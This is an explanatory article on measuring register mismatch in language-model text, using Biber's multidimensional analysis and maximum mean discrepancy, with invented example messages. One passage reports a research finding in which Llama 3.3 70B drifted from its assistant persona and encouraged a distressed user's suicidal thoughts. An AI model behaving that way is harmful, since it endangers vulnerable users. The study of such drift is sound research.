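# Measuring whether an AI assistant's character carries over into contexts that call for different behaviour

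## What register is, and how an assistant's character can get in its way

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that sell these models as chatbots train them further to act as one character, an assistant who is helpful, courteous and thorough. People also use the models to write texts where an assistant's manner is out of place, such as dialogue for a novel, a short news item, or the lines of a rude shopkeeper in a game. Linguists call the variety of language that belongs to a situation a register, and they have spent decades counting how grammar and vocabulary change between registers. In the past few years, researchers have applied the same counts to text written by language models to find out whether it changes between registers as people's language does.

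Take a small case. Someone asks a chatbot for a text message to a close friend, calling off dinner that evening because of work. Neither of the messages below is real; both serve only as illustration. A person might write:

> ugh so sorry, can't do tonight, work's a mess. thursday?

A model with an assistant's habits might produce:

> Hi Sam! I'm so sorry, but I won't be able to make it to dinner tonight because something urgent has come up at work. I completely understand if this is frustrating, and I was really looking forward to seeing you. Would Thursday work instead? If it would help, I'm happy to suggest a few restaurants that might suit us both!

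The second message contains no error and would be fine for a client, but Sam may wonder who wrote it, or whether the two of them have quarrelled. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem: a text can be correct in content and still seem unnatural to human readers because its mix of linguistic features does not fit the context.

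### Register, genre, style and dialect

Biber and Conrad's textbook *Register, Genre, and Style* defines a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. To describe a register, an analyst sets out the situation, finds the linguistic features that are especially common in it, and explains what those features do there. In one of the book's samples, a group of friends are walking to a restaurant. They often say "I" because they are talking about their own plans and opinions, and they say "you" and ask questions because the others are there to answer. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and has little reason to mention private feelings, so news reports contain few of these features. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions.

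Biber and Conrad sort the situation itself under seven headings, which Gracheva (2023) reprints in a dissertation on how language varies between people and between situations. Applied to the message to Sam, they come out roughly like this:

| Situational factor | In the dinner message | Likely effect on the language |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | one writer, one reader, no onlookers | "I" and "you", often left unsaid |
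| Relations among them | close friends, equal standing, much shared knowledge | no need to explain which dinner, little need to reassure |
| Channel | writing, on a phone | short; missing capitals pass without notice |
| Processing circumstances | typed in seconds, read at a glance | fragments, few subordinate clauses |
| Setting | private, two different places | a question can expect a quick answer |
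| Purposes | cancel, and fix another day | an apology, a reason, a proposal |
| Topic | everyday life | ordinary words |

The assistant-like version has a register, but it is the wrong one for Sam. It would suit other entries in the middle column: a reader whose standing is uncertain, little shared knowledge, and time to revise.

The situation comes first, and the language follows from it. Biber and Conrad illustrate this by imagining the reverse, in which a person at a computer feels an urge to produce pronouns and questions and then looks for a conversation to put them in. People mostly adjust their language to the situation without effort. Lüdeling, Szucsich and colleagues (2024), in *Register*, start from the observation that speakers seem to know what is appropriate in which situation, typically without having been told. Schools do have to teach some registers, especially academic prose.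 Biber and Conrad also mention non-native speakers who are criticised for sounding "like a book" when they talk, which is much the same fault as in the chatbot's message to Sam.

Texts also vary by genre, dialect and personal style, which are easy to confuse with register. Genre concerns the conventions that structure a complete text, which may appear only once in it, such as the "Hi Sam!" that opens a letter. Dialect depends on who is speaking. Gracheva traces the distinction between dialect and register to the linguist Michael Halliday, who separated variation by user (region, class, age) from variation by use. Writers in Glasgow and Houston would use different words to cancel dinner with a friend because their dialects differ, even though the situation is the same.

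Personal style is harder to distinguish from register, because it shows in the same features. Biber and Conrad separate the two by how the analyst interprets a feature. Register features serve the situation, while style features reflect the taste of an author or a period. Chatbots have styles too, and in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) propose the word "aidiolect" for the default style of a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini, after "idiolect", one person's way of using a language. A recognisable style becomes a register problem only when the language fails to change with the situation. A novelist who is fond of semicolons may still write very differently to a friend and to a publisher.

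A register mismatch is a measured gap between a model's language in a situation and the language people use in that situation. The human texts used for comparison have to come from the same situation because, as Biber (2012) argues in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, an average over all of English describes no register accurately. One of his examples is the optional "that" in sentences like "I thought (that) you did it". In samples of 1,000 such clauses from each register, academic writers kept the word 94% of the time, newspaper writers 73% and people in conversation 14%. A model that kept it 60% of the time would be at about the average of these three rates without matching the rate in any of the registers.

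Biber and Conrad allow registers to be defined at any level of generality, from academic prose down to the methods sections of medical papers. Even a familiar category can vary internally. Gracheva studied speech and writing from 112 people in seven registers, including text messages, and points to topic as one source of variation within a register. Lüdeling and colleagues report that a single text can contain several registers. "Text messages" may therefore be too broad a category to judge the message to Sam against, since people don't cancel on a friend the way they cancel on a dentist.

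### How a model acquires an assistant's character

During pre-training, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. The result is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction takes more than grammar. They give a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible next line depends on what each of them believes and wants. Likewise, continuing a forum thread means imitating the writing styles of the people in it. A base model has no single manner of writing, so if it is given the start of a text thread between friends, it will tend to continue the thread in the same style.

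Developers can get a crude assistant from a base model by prompting it with a transcript in which an assistant behaves helpfully, adding a new request, and letting the model continue. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt that held fourteen such conversations. Post-training makes this character the default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists processes that post-training may include: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning, and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. In reinforcement learning, a second model trained on human judgements scores the replies, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The training material consists of dialogues between a user and an assistant, and the training adjusts the model to produce the assistant replies the developer prefers. The tuned model's default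 character, including its tone, habits and norms, is the assistant persona.

Developers do not choose every trait of that character. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that even the people shaping the Assistant do not fully know who it is, since associations in the pre-training text also form its personality. Marks and colleagues propose that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply, and that training shifts the model's representation of the Assistant towards that sort of character. Applied to manners, this would explain how many warm, careful replies could leave a model warm and careful in general. It does not settle the case of the dinner message, though, because a competent assistant can also be a competent ghostwriter, who would have sent Sam the first version. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is.

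While preparing their experiment, Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts to continue. Base models did so, but post-trained models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, answering questions that occurred in it, summarising it or rating it. The researchers had to add an instruction to carry on in the same manner and style. They suspected that post-training flattens a model, so that it loses the ability to simulate people unlike a helpful assistant. They called this impression subjective and set out to test it.

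### Carry-over and persona drift

Carry-over happens when the assistant persona's habits appear in a context that calls for different ones. The literature has no settled name for it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) calls it "assistant bias" when a model that should be talking as a user falls back on long, polite turns full of explanation. Some writers call it "leakage" and others "bleed". "Bleed" was already a term in live-action role-playing games, where, as *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) explains, it means that a character's feelings spill over into the player's own life. The term fits language models a little awkwardly, because in carry-over the model's default persona spills over into the role it is playing.

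Persona drift is the opposite of the failure in the message to Sam, where the model sounded like an assistant when it should have sounded like a friend. In persona drift, the model loses the assistant persona when users need it. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues simulated, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gradually moved away from its usual character while talking with a user in emotional distress, and ended by encouraging thoughts of suicide. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings reliably caused drift, while coding and how-to questions kept the models in their default persona.

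The same model can drift out of the assistant persona too easily and also keep it when asked to be someone else. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the persona, but also found that models told to be a lawyer or a researcher typically still identified themselves as an AI while offering the lawyer's or researcher's services. Pushing a model's internal activity towards the assistant end of a direction they call the Assistant Axis made it resist role-play prompts more, and pushing it the other way made it take on other identities more readily. Correcting drift by holding a model closer to the assistant might therefore make carry-over worse. The kind of fiction also seems to matter. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that characters a model plays in conversation keep the assistant's core traits, while characters in a story it narrates do not.

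"Drift" is ambiguous when an agent loses a persona that a developer assigned. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when a persona loses its privileged place in the system-level instructions but remains visible in the conversation. It describes an agent with the identity "Paul" on the chat service Discord. After an ordinary greeting, the agent treated Paul as a third party and denied that it could communicate with the user through Discord. The agent drifted from Paul by returning to the assistant's default, so the episode is also a case of carry-over.

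### Surface style, stance and conduct

Much of the evidence about which habits carry over comes from simulated users. Developers testing a customer-service agent, for example, often ask a tuned model to play the customer. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) notes that models post-trained to be perfect assistants write cooperative, structured turns in this role and miss the inconsistency of real users. These habits are of different kinds, and a model may lose one while keeping another.

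Surface style covers sentence structure, length, vocabulary and layout, including headings. In the message to Sam, it accounts for the complete sentences and the "because" clause. The simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) were also too verbose, and only 1.0% of the turns from OpenAI's GPT-4o counted as short. Stance is the attitude a text expresses towards its reader and its own claims, including warmth, hedging and reassurance, as in "I completely understand if this is frustrating". *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found more politeness markers, hedging and face-saving in simulated users than in real ones. Phrases such as "Could you" and "May I ask" made up a large share of the simulated users' vocabulary.

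Conduct is what the text does, such as offering help, adding disclaimers or refusing. The offer to suggest restaurants is one example. Another is the behaviour of simulated customers who, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, volunteered all the relevant information at the start, cooperated through the agent's mistakes and never expressed real frustration. As a result, agents succeeded with up to 77.8% of simulated customers but only 63.6% of human ones, so the test overstated their performance. *Deep Persona* (2026) tests conduct directly by having an evaluator ask a character for something outside its role, such as a carrot cake recipe from someone who is there for therapy. The character passes if it refuses as that person would. It fails if it supplies a recipe or gives a stock "I can't do that", because an assistant might do either.

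Counting features works best for surface style. Nieth and colleagues use 67 features that the linguist Douglas Biber assembled to compare registers, all of them words or grammatical constructions that a program can count. Headings are not on that list but are easy to count separately. Counting measures only part of stance. A program can count hedges and apologies, but "so sorry" occurs in both messages to Sam, and the count cannot show that the reassurance around it is unwanted in one of them. Counting misses most of conduct. The restaurant offer is an ordinary English sentence, and someone has to judge whether a friend would make it, as the evaluator in *Deep Persona* judges the answer about the cake. A model that gives the recipe could still closely match human feature counts.

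### From a mismatch to its cause

Anyone with suitable human texts can observe a register mismatch. Calling it overgeneralised character, meaning that the assistant persona carries over into situations where it does not belong, is a claim about its cause that the mismatch alone does not establish. The dinner message has other possible explanations. The request may have specified only "a friend", without indicating how close, and a careful human stranger with so little information might also have written something stiff. Or the model may have copied its habits from another model. *PersonaFactory* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on a teacher model's conversations, with no instructions to vary the assistant's style, inherited the teacher's defaults, producing replies two to two and a half times longer, with headers in about three quarters of them. A model can copy such formatting without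 any underlying character. The training data may also contain too few examples of the voice in question, in which case the base model should do badly too.

Linguists have misinterpreted this kind of mismatch in people. Bilingual speakers who grew up with a family language, such as German in the United States, use certain constructions in formal settings where standard speakers would not. Researchers had attributed some of these to gradual loss of the language. Lüdeling and colleagues summarise work that found the same constructions in monolinguals' informal speech and concluded that the bilinguals were extending an informal register to formal situations, which is called register levelling. For a tuned model, the nearest equivalent to the comparison with monolinguals is a comparison with its own base model in the same situations. If the mismatch is just as large in the base model, post-training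 cannot have caused it. If it appears only after post-training, character is the likeliest cause only if the mismatch also runs towards the assistant's particular habits and changes when developers change the persona but leave the rest of the training alone.

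## How Biber's method turns a text into scores

To compare a tuned model's texts with its base model's, or either with people's, researchers usually use multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber set out in his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*. A program counts 67 features in each text, and a statistical procedure condenses the counts into six scales, called dimensions. One runs from chatty, interactive language to dense informational prose. Biber derived the scales from 481 mostly British texts in 23 registers. Researchers who study language models have mostly reused his scales instead of building new ones.

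### From words to rates

First, a program called a tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and further rules use those labels to recognise constructions. A simple word search would not be enough, because a word like "that" has several uses. It points at something in "that dinner", opens a relative clause in "the dinner that we planned", and opens a different kind of clause in "I thought that you were coming". Biber's list has a separate feature for each of these uses. It also includes the "that" omitted from "I thought you were coming", which the program has to infer from the surrounding words.

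Biber never released his tagger to the public. *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, which presents an open alternative, points out that closed software makes published results hard to reproduce. It also notes that an appendix to Biber's book describes the tagger's rules in detail. Others have used those rules to rebuild it. The best-known free version is the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT), by the linguist Andrea Nini, which also plots a text on Biber's dimensions and identifies the text type closest to it. Milička and colleagues used MAT for their English texts, while Nieth and colleagues used pybiber, another free program.

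Next, the program converts the counts into rates per 1,000 words, because longer texts tend to have higher counts. The two exceptions are average word length and the type/token ratio, which measures how varied the vocabulary is. Biber computed that ratio on the first 400 words of each text because writers repeat more words as a text gets longer.

A rate differs from a preference, and Biber complains that linguists often confuse the two. The percentages given earlier for the optional "that" are preferences. Academic writers had the highest percentage, but the optional "that" appears more often in newspapers because they contain far more clauses that can take it. Possessives show the same effect. Speakers prefer "the team's plan" to "the plan of the team", but the form with "'s" occurs only about 800 times per million words of conversation, against 2,300 in academic writing and 9,000 in newspapers.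 Multidimensional analysis uses rates, which describe what a reader encounters, and computes them separately for each text. If an analyst pooled all the conversations in a corpus, they would have only one observation for conversation and could not tell how much one conversation differs from another.

### Factor analysis and the six dimensions

Many of the 67 rates rise and fall together. Texts with a lot of contractions tend to have a lot of "you" as well, and relatively few nouns. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between all 2,211 pairs of features and looks for a handful of unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced them. For one feature in one text, the model is:

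> z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λₘfₘ + e

Here z is the feature's rate, rescaled so that its average over all the texts is zero. Each f is the text's position on one factor, and e is the part the factors don't explain. The λs are the loadings. A loading near 1 means the feature closely follows the factor, a loading near 0 means the two are barely related, and a negative loading means the feature becomes rarer as the factor rises.

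The arithmetic produces only loadings, so a linguist has to name each factor by looking at the features with large loadings and asking what function they might share in the texts where they occur together. On Biber's first factor, contractions and private verbs (verbs for mental states, such as "think" and "know") have loadings of about 0.9, and "you" has a slightly lower one. Nouns have a loading of −0.8, and long words, adjectives placed before nouns, and prepositions also have negative loadings. People talking face to face about what they think, with no time to plan, use many of the features with positive loadings, while writers with time to pack information into noun phrases use many of those with negative loadings. Biber therefore called the dimension "involved versus informational production".

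Another linguist could accept the loadings but dispute that name. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019), a survey, reports that analyses of quite different corpora have found Biber's factors again, so the factors are unlikely to be an accident of his 481 texts.

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
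| 1 | involved production | informational production | private verbs, contractions, "I", "you", present tense | nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns, varied vocabulary |
| 2 | narrative | non-narrative | past tense, "he", "she" and "they", "had left", verbs of saying | none |
| 3 | explicit reference | situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns such as "development" | "here", "tonight" and other adverbs |
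| 4 | overt persuasion | neutral exposition | infinitives, "will" and "would", "must" and "should", "if" clauses, verbs such as "urge" | none |
| 5 | abstract information | non-abstract information | passives, "therefore" and similar connectives | none |
| 6 | on-line elaboration | integrated information | "that" clauses after verbs and adjectives, "this" and "those" | none |

"On-line" here refers to language that people produce in real time, adding clauses as they think of them, not to the internet.

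A feature needs a loading of at least 0.35, positive or negative, to enter a dimension, and it counts only on the dimension where its loading is largest. A seventh factor had only one feature that met these conditions, the verbs "seem" and "appear", so the standard set of six dimensions leaves it out. Four of the six have no features that lower the score, so a low score on Dimension 2, for example, means only that the text has few markers of storytelling. Readers comparing papers may also need to check the direction of Dimension 3, because Milička and colleagues list situation-dependent reference as its positive pole, although the features with positive loadings are those of explicit reference.

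### The dimension score

Once the dimensions exist, scoring a new text takes no further factor analysis. The analyst first standardises each rate against a reference corpus, which for Biber's scales means the texts he used in 1988:

> z = (rate in the text − mean rate in the reference corpus) ÷ standard deviation in the reference corpus

A z of +1 means that the feature is one standard deviation more frequent than average. Without this step, nouns would swamp everything else, because they are so much more common than, say, questions with "what" or "why". The score then follows from addition and subtraction:

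> dimension score = sum of z for the features with positive loadings − sum of z for the features with negative loadings

Published accounts disagree about whether the loadings also act as weights. The University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores*, a web guide that follows a 1998 textbook by Biber, Conrad and Reppen, gives the plain sum above, in which every feature has equal weight. Nieth and colleagues write that the score combines the features "using the weights" from Biber's book. Biber used the plain sum in 1988. He used the loadings only to choose which features went into a score and with which sign.

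The choice changes the size of the numbers. Dimension 1 has 28 features, 23 positive and 5 negative. A text that is one standard deviation away from the average on all of them, each in the involved direction, scores 28 as a plain sum but only about 19 if the analyst multiplies by the loadings. Weighted scores can still rank a set of texts against one another. They cannot go next to Biber's published averages, which are plain sums:

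| Register | Mean score on Dimension 1 (Biber, 1988) |
|---|---|
| Face-to-face conversation | 35.3 |
| Personal letters | 19.5 |
| General fiction | −0.8 |
| Academic prose | −14.9 |

The mean score for conversation averages about one and a quarter standard deviations per feature across 28 features. Personal letters score closer to conversation than to academic prose, even though they are written and the reader can't interrupt, so a text message to a friend should also score high.

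### Scoring the two messages to Sam

The two invented messages from the first section illustrate the arithmetic for three of the 28 features. The human message ("ugh so sorry, can't do tonight, work's a mess. thursday?") has 10 words, with two contractions, no first-person pronouns and three nouns. The assistant-like message has 60 words, with three contractions, six first-person pronouns and five nouns. Biber's list treats "tonight" as an adverb of time, not a noun. The reference means and standard deviations below are invented round numbers.

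| Feature | Invented mean | Invented standard deviation | Human message: rate | z | Assistant message: rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 15 | 20 | 200 | 9.25 | 50 | 1.75 |
| First-person pronouns (+) | 30 | 25 | 0 | −1.20 | 100 | 2.80 |
| Nouns (−) | 180 | 40 | 300 | 3.00 | 83 | −2.42 |

The human message's score is 9.25 − 1.20 − 3.00 = 5.05, and the assistant's is 1.75 + 2.80 + 2.42 = 6.97.

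So the stiff message scores as slightly more involved than the casual one. Part of the reason is that the friend drops "I" wherever the reader can guess it, and with the small words gone, much of what remains is nouns. The assistant writes in full sentences and has to put "I" in almost all of them.

The rest is due to length. If the friend had typed "cannot" for "can't", the human score would have fallen from 5.05 to 0.05, because one word in ten is 100 per 1,000, or five of the invented standard deviations. In a 400-word text, one contraction more or less would move the score by only an eighth of a point. Rates from very short texts are also misleading, and more careful counting cannot fix this. One "I" in a four-word message gives the same rate as 250 in a thousand-word text, but only the longer text would be strange.

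Nieth and colleagues put the threshold for stable counts at about 400 words. They cut all their texts, human and generated, at the first sentence end after that point, with 440 words as a soft limit. Biber's *Methodological issues regarding corpus-based analyses of linguistic variation* (1990) had already addressed sample size and found the corpora of the time adequate for many analyses. Hardly any text messages reach 400 words, so a researcher would have to combine a whole thread or study longer conversations instead.

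The two messages score quite differently on Dimension 4. The assistant's contains "won't", two cases of "would", two "if" clauses, two infinitives and the verb "suggest", all of which raise the score, while the human's contains none of these. But the assistant is hardly trying to persuade Sam of anything. It uses these features to be considerate and make offers. The name "overt persuasion" suited the texts Biber looked at but may not suit an assistant's courtesy, so an analyst who finds a model high on this dimension should read some of the texts before calling it pushy.

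### Dimensions and favourite words

Much of the popular discussion of AI writing is about models' favourite words, the best known being "delve". A list of these words can help identify machine-written text, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model has misjudged a situation, because a favourite word may be only a matter of style.

Milička and colleagues argue for using dimensions rather than catalogues of quirks because features that occur together usually have a common cause. If a model's story has fewer past-tense verbs than a human one, and also fewer cases of "he" and "she", both are probably signs that the text is less narrative. Describing the difference this way also shows what is wrong with the story, which a percentage for each feature would not.

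Comparing six scores instead of 67 separate features also reduces the number of false positives. Testing 67 features separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce, on average, about three "significant" differences even between two sets of texts that do not really differ. Having only six scores also makes it easier to state a prediction in advance, for instance that a model with an assistant's habits will shift casual conversation towards the informational end of Dimension 1.

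A total doesn't show how much each feature contributed to it. The two messages to Sam ended up less than two points apart, although one used more contractions and the other more pronouns. A careful study therefore reports the individual features along with the dimensions, or uses a measure that compares all the features at once.

### Where the scores go wrong

A tagger could also misread the human message to Sam. In "work's a mess", the "'s" is short for "is", but after a noun it could also be a possessive. A program that tags it as a possessive will miss a contraction, which on the invented figures again lowers the score by five points. Missing capitals and words like "ugh" cause similar problems. Casual human writing has more of these features than an assistant's tidy prose, so tagging errors may be more common in the human texts and create a difference in scores that doesn't reflect the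 language.

Even when taggers make no errors, they differ in how they define a feature. In *Appendix C — Linguistic Features*, Le Foll notes that Biber's tagger and MAT find adjectives placed before nouns by elimination. They first pick out adjectives that follow a verb, as in "the room was quiet", and then look at the rest. Le Foll lists this as a difference from the MFTE. A Lancaster University guide states that full comparability with the 1988 dimensions requires output from Biber's own tagger, and offers MAT as the free substitute. The minimum precaution is to run the same program over the human and the generated texts. Nieth and colleagues did this even for a corpus of recorded conversations that was already tagged, because a second tagger would have introduced a bias.

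The reference corpus is also old. Biber published in 1988, and most of the written texts he used first appeared in 1961, so text messages are scored on a scale that predates them. Comparing a model with present-day people reduces the problem, since both sets of texts are scored on the same scale, but that scale may still lack a dimension that matters now. The alternative is to run a new factor analysis on new texts, as Gracheva (2023) did in *Linguistic Variation Across Texts* with a corpus that includes emails and text messages. The analysis produced four dimensions. The first, "oral elaboration versus information density", sounds much like Biber's first, but the fourth, "evidence-based stance", has no obvious counterpart among his six. However, scores on new scales cannot be compared with decades of older results.

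Besides the headings and unwanted reassurance already mentioned, the counts don't measure how a whole text is organised, since, as Argamon observes, the features in most such studies are local. They also don't measure whether the text is true. If the friend is free on Saturday and not on Thursday, the message is useless, but swapping one day for the other would leave every count the same. Nieth and colleagues likewise say of their own results that the texts closest to the human pattern need not be fluent, accurate or convincing.

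Finally, the six dimensions belong to English. For a later book Biber carried out separate analyses of Korean, Somali and Nukulaelae Tuvaluan, a Polynesian language. Czech shows why a translation of the English list would not do. Its speakers normally leave out subject pronouns, because the verb ending already shows the person, so a low rate of "I" means something different there. For their Czech texts, Milička and colleagues used a model that Cvrček and others had built from 137 features of Czech. It has eight dimensions:

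| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dynamic | static |
| 2 | spontaneous | prepared |
| 3 | more cohesion | less cohesion |
| 4 | several themes | one theme |
| 5 | more marking of the addressee | less marking of the addressee |
| 6 | general | particular |
| 7 | looking ahead | looking back |
| 8 | attitudinal | factual |

Addressing the reader has its own dimension in Czech, whereas in English "you" is one of the 28 features on Dimension 1. Addressing the reader too much would therefore affect a model's score on a different scale in each language, and two-point shifts on those scales are not equivalent.

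## How to elicit the text and compute the mismatch

To measure a mismatch, researchers need a model to write something that people have also written. The form of the request affects the result, and studies use two kinds of prompt. A continuation prompt gives the model the start of a human text and asks for more in the same style. A situation prompt describes who is writing, to whom and why, but not how the text should sound. For the message to Sam, a continuation prompt would contain the last few weeks of the two friends' thread, while a situation prompt would describe them as friends who have known each other for years and text most days.

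### Continuation prompts

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts. They gave a model the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second chunk. The second chunk therefore has the same author, topic and audience as the first. The method also works with base models, since they continue text by default.

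The weakness of the design is that the model can copy the sample. A model that sees contractions in every line can keep using them without any sense of why friends write that way. Nieth and colleagues object that such a test mainly measures what the model learned in pre-training. A continuation prompt also probably understates how far the model would stray without a sample. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concede this in *Narrative Flattening*, where models finished short stories after reading between 40% and 90% of them. They treat their estimates as a lower bound because the opening anchors tone and topic. A failure under a continuation prompt is therefore strong evidence, since the model had the right style in front of it.

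Cleaning the output can lower the estimate further. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes tuned models that opened with remarks such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style". The researchers cut these remarks, along with refusals, from the clean version of their corpus. That helps a study that counts adjectives, but these openings are among the clearest examples of carry-over, and a study that uses only the clean texts will miss them. The raw versions remain available. Reinhart and colleagues dropped a text if any of their six models refused it or gave an unusably short answer, which left 8,290 of 12,000 texts. If the dropped texts were mostly violent or obscene passages, the remaining ones are those an assistant readily accepts.

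Continuation prompts can exaggerate the effect of post-training. Tuned models need an instruction to continue the text, while base models usually get the text alone, so a difference caused by the instruction can be mistaken for an effect of training. Li and colleagues checked for this by putting the instruction in front of the story for the base model too. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone cut the variety of style across the base model's continuations from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level. It made little difference on two collections of less polished fiction.

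### Situation prompts

Nieth and colleagues write a separate prompt for each text from the information that came with the human original. For a recorded conversation, the prompt gives the speakers' ages, dialects and occupations, how they are related, where they are, and what they talk about, but none of their words. The model has to infer that two sisters talking over the washing-up will not use many subordinate clauses. This is closer to ordinary use, since people who want a message cancelling dinner rarely paste in 500 words of the thread first.

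Some of the prompts reveal part of the register. For academic papers, the model receives the title and the abstract, which is itself academic prose. For news, it receives a one-sentence summary of the article. For conversation, it receives a list of facts about the conversation, which reads nothing like speech. A model could therefore do worse on conversation partly because that prompt contains fewer hints.

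A situation prompt can overstate the mismatch in other ways. The sisters know far more about each other than any list of facts contains. They were also talking, whereas the model is writing a script. A novelist with the same list would leave out most of the false starts and half-finished sentences that a recording picks up. A fairer baseline would be dialogues people wrote from the same prompts, because otherwise the measured gap includes the ordinary difference between speech and written dialogue.

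Nieth and colleagues also begin every reply with the words "Certainly, here is my answer:" and let the model continue. This probably discourages the model from adding its own preamble, but it also means that every story and conversation starts with a phrase typical of an assistant, which may make the rest of the text more assistant-like.

The greatest limitation is that base models tend not to follow instructions, so Nieth and colleagues tested only tuned ones. Their design measures the case that matters to users, but it cannot support claims about post-training, which require a comparison with a base model. A compromise is to add a few human-written examples from the same register on other subjects, as they did in some runs, using up to three. A base model could in principle continue a series of descriptions, each followed by its text.

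The prompt's wording also affects the measured distance. When Nieth and colleagues rewrote their conversation prompt in four other ways, the distances changed but the ranking of the models did not. Comparisons are therefore safest between models that received the same prompt.

### The shift on each dimension

With human and model texts in hand, the simplest measure is the difference between their dimension scores. Milička and colleagues compute it for each text and each dimension:

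> shift = score of the human second part − score of the model's continuation

As they define it, a positive shift on Dimension 1 means that the model's text is less involved than the human one.

A shift of three points may be large on one dimension and trivial on another, because people are not equally steady on all of them. Even within a single text, an author's style moves. In the English corpus, the second parts of the human texts scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first parts. Milička and colleagues therefore use the human texts as their own yardstick. They take the difference between the two parts of every human text, estimate the standard error of those differences by repeatedly resampling the texts, and divide by it:

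> b = average shift ÷ standard error of (human second part − human first part)

For a single number per model, they then take the length of the vector formed by the values of b on all the dimensions, which for English is:

> B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

A model with b = 8 on Dimension 1, b = 6 on Dimension 3 and zero on the other dimensions has B = 10. A model with −8 and −6 on the same two dimensions also has B = 10, although its texts deviate in the opposite direction. Milička and colleagues recommend using B only as a first indication, and using b or the scores of individual texts for more detailed analysis.

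Dividing by a standard error has an awkward consequence. A standard error measures how precisely the researcher knows an average, and it shrinks as the number of texts grows:

> standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of texts)

In an invented example, a model's texts are 3 points too low and the differences between human halves have a standard deviation of 8. With 500 texts, the standard error is 0.36 and b is 8.4. With 2,000 texts, the standard error is 0.18 and b is 16.8, though the model writes as before. Dividing the 3 points by the standard deviation instead would give 0.375 in both cases.

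This matters only when someone compares corpora, because within one corpus every model is tested on nearly the same number of texts. The Czech corpus has 676 texts and eight dimensions, and the English one has 500 texts and six. A model that was equally far off in both languages, in standard deviations on every dimension, would have a B about a third larger in Czech. Milička and colleagues found a much wider gap than that, so their conclusion that models do worse in Czech still holds, but the gap in B overstates how much worse.

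### Maximum mean discrepancy

Averages can agree while the texts differ. If half of a model's conversations are far too stiff and the other half far too chatty, the average shift may be zero. Nieth and colleagues therefore compare whole collections with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. They treat each text as a point with 67 coordinates, one for each Biber feature, after rescaling every feature by its average and spread in the human corpus for that register. A function called a kernel then converts the distance between two points into a similarity. The kernel here is the radial basis function (RBF), whose usual form is:

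> k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

Two texts with identical features have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. The squared MMD combines three averages:

> MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

If the average similarity is 0.60 between human texts, 0.70 between model texts, and 0.55 between a human text and a model text, then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. If the two collections come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. Gretton and colleagues prove that with a suitable kernel, such as this one, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore depends on how features vary and occur together as well as on their averages, and would be above zero for the half-stiff, half-chatty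 model.

Two samples of human writing also differ from each other. To measure a baseline, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of 600 human texts from the same register and computed the MMD² between them. The upper end of the 95% interval was about 0.0025 in every register. If a model's MMD² is above that value, its texts differ from the human texts more than another sample of human texts normally would.

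Part of that baseline comes from the formula itself. Nieth and colleagues use a version that includes each text's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and so raises the result. Gretton and colleagues call this estimate biased and also give an unbiased one, which leaves those pairs out and can be slightly negative. With 600 texts on each side, the bias alone should be somewhere between 0.001 and 0.002, depending on the exact form of the kernel. It affects the model's distance in much the same way, so the comparison remains fair. But the baseline mostly reflects the number of texts and is a poor measure of how varied people are in a given register. A distance above the baseline shows that a difference exists, but doesn't show that any reader would notice it.

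For the same reason, the baseline cannot make distances comparable between registers. Nieth and colleagues rescale the features separately for each register and set σ to the median distance between that register's texts, so a distance of 0.2 for conversation and one of 0.1 for news are on different scales. Dividing each distance by its baseline does not help much when the baseline is about 0.0025 in every register.

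Setting σ to the median distance is a convention called the median heuristic. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, note that it works well in many circumstances but that little theory explains why. Researchers also apply it differently. Nieth and colleagues keep σ fixed within a register so that they can compare models, while Li and colleagues reset it for each pair of collections. Li and colleagues' points are also single sentences placed by a neural network trained to represent style, whereas Nieth and colleagues use whole texts placed by grammatical counts. The two studies' values therefore can't be compared, even though the measure has the same name in both.

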